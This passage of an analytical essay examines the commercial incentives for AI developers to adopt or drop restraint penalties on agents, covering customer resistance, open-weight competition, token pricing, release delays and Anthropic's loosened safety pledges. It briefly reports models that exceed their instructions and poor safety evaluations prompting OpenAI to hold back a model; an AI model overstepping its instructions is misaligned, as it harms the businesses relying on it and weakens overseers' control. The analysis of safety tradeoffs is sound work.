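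The safeguard protected possible victims of cyberattacks but required customers to give up privacy. Customers resisted and a rival offered them an alternative, which is consistent with the first view. But Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a weaker version that burdened customers less, rather than dropping it entirely. A developer might similarly replace a clumsy impact penalty with one that interferes less with the agent's work.

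Some customers want less restraint. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion. Anthropic earns money from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would reduce its sales.

A powerful government customer can also punish a developer for being careful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models in 2026, and when the company refused, the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. Those guardrails restrict what customers may do, while safety penalties apply to what an agent does by accident, so a buyer who objects to the guardrails might well still want the penalties.

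The budget penalty raises a different conflict, because customers want an agent that finishes the job with fewer tokens, but a developer that charges by the token then earns less from each job. Anthropic calls its pricing "pay-for-intelligence" and expects usage charges to remain most of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If a penalty cut token use by 36%, as in the earlier mathematics experiment, customers would have to run about 56% more tasks to restore the lost revenue. Competition eases the conflict, since customers can compare the total bill for the same job. Using fewer tokens per job also lets a developer short of computing power serve more customers with the chips it has.

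### Cheaper open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give customers more choice and put pressure on prices. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they perform about four months behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

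A two-week delay for each new agent would use up about 11% of a four-month lead. That is a small loss, but more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak reports that the company warns investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints". The warning is close to an admission that k is above zero, although it covers all of Anthropic's safety measures and gives no figure.

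On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers evidently pay extra for something the open models lack. That could be reliability, which restraint penalties might improve, but it could just as well be raw capability.

A buyer who downloads an open model can also train it further and remove its penalties. The buyer would probably keep an impact penalty that protects their own files, but would keep one that protects strangers only for as long as they wanted it.

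### What delays cost and who accepted them

Developers have sometimes given up sales or time for safety. The known cases concern when a company trains or releases a model, not its restraint penalties, but they show how companies behave when caution means giving something up.

In 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2026, the company held back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later saying that this delay likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

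Anthropic has also loosened its promises. In 2023 it committed to defining its ASL-4 safety measures before it reached the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and Anthropic later said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change fits the view that competition removes restraint, since the new exception refers directly to rivals.

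OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Customers may have influenced the decision. A model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to a business, and an investment analyst told the newspaper that "model misbehavior" raises the question of whether AI companies can keep growing. But OpenAI also faced regulators and the risk of another break-in, so the decision doesn't show how much the market mattered.

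Anthropic's six-week delay, described earlier, did not follow an incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei as calling the resulting delays "costly".

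Tech Trenches is sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody else can confirm how far it moved. The company had released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the products earning money that quarter had arrived on time. Anthropic had also told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying the start of training by more than a month. That disclosure is better evidence of a real delay than the essay is, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

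The prospectus does not state the cost of the delay, but its figures suggest what it could be. Suppose a new model earns most of its money in the 26 weeks before a rival's model overtakes it, and the rival's date doesn't change. A six-week release delay would then remove 23% of that period, and a two-week delay from the restraint penalties would remove about 8%. A delay at the start of training may cost less, because the company can make up some of the time later.

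Lost sales reduce profit more when costs are fixed. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $269 billion for computing, largely regardless of how much it uses. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, thezvi notes, so an 11% fall in revenue with unchanged costs would have eliminated that profit. The company could easily survive such a quarter, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its main reason to fear a delay is that a rival might take its position.

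Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

Part of Anthropic's work during the delay is more closely related to the restraint penalties. Mathur reports that the company is improving its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains agents, to make its models better aligned. That could mean stronger penalties for side effects, but better-designed tasks could also improve alignment without an added penalty.
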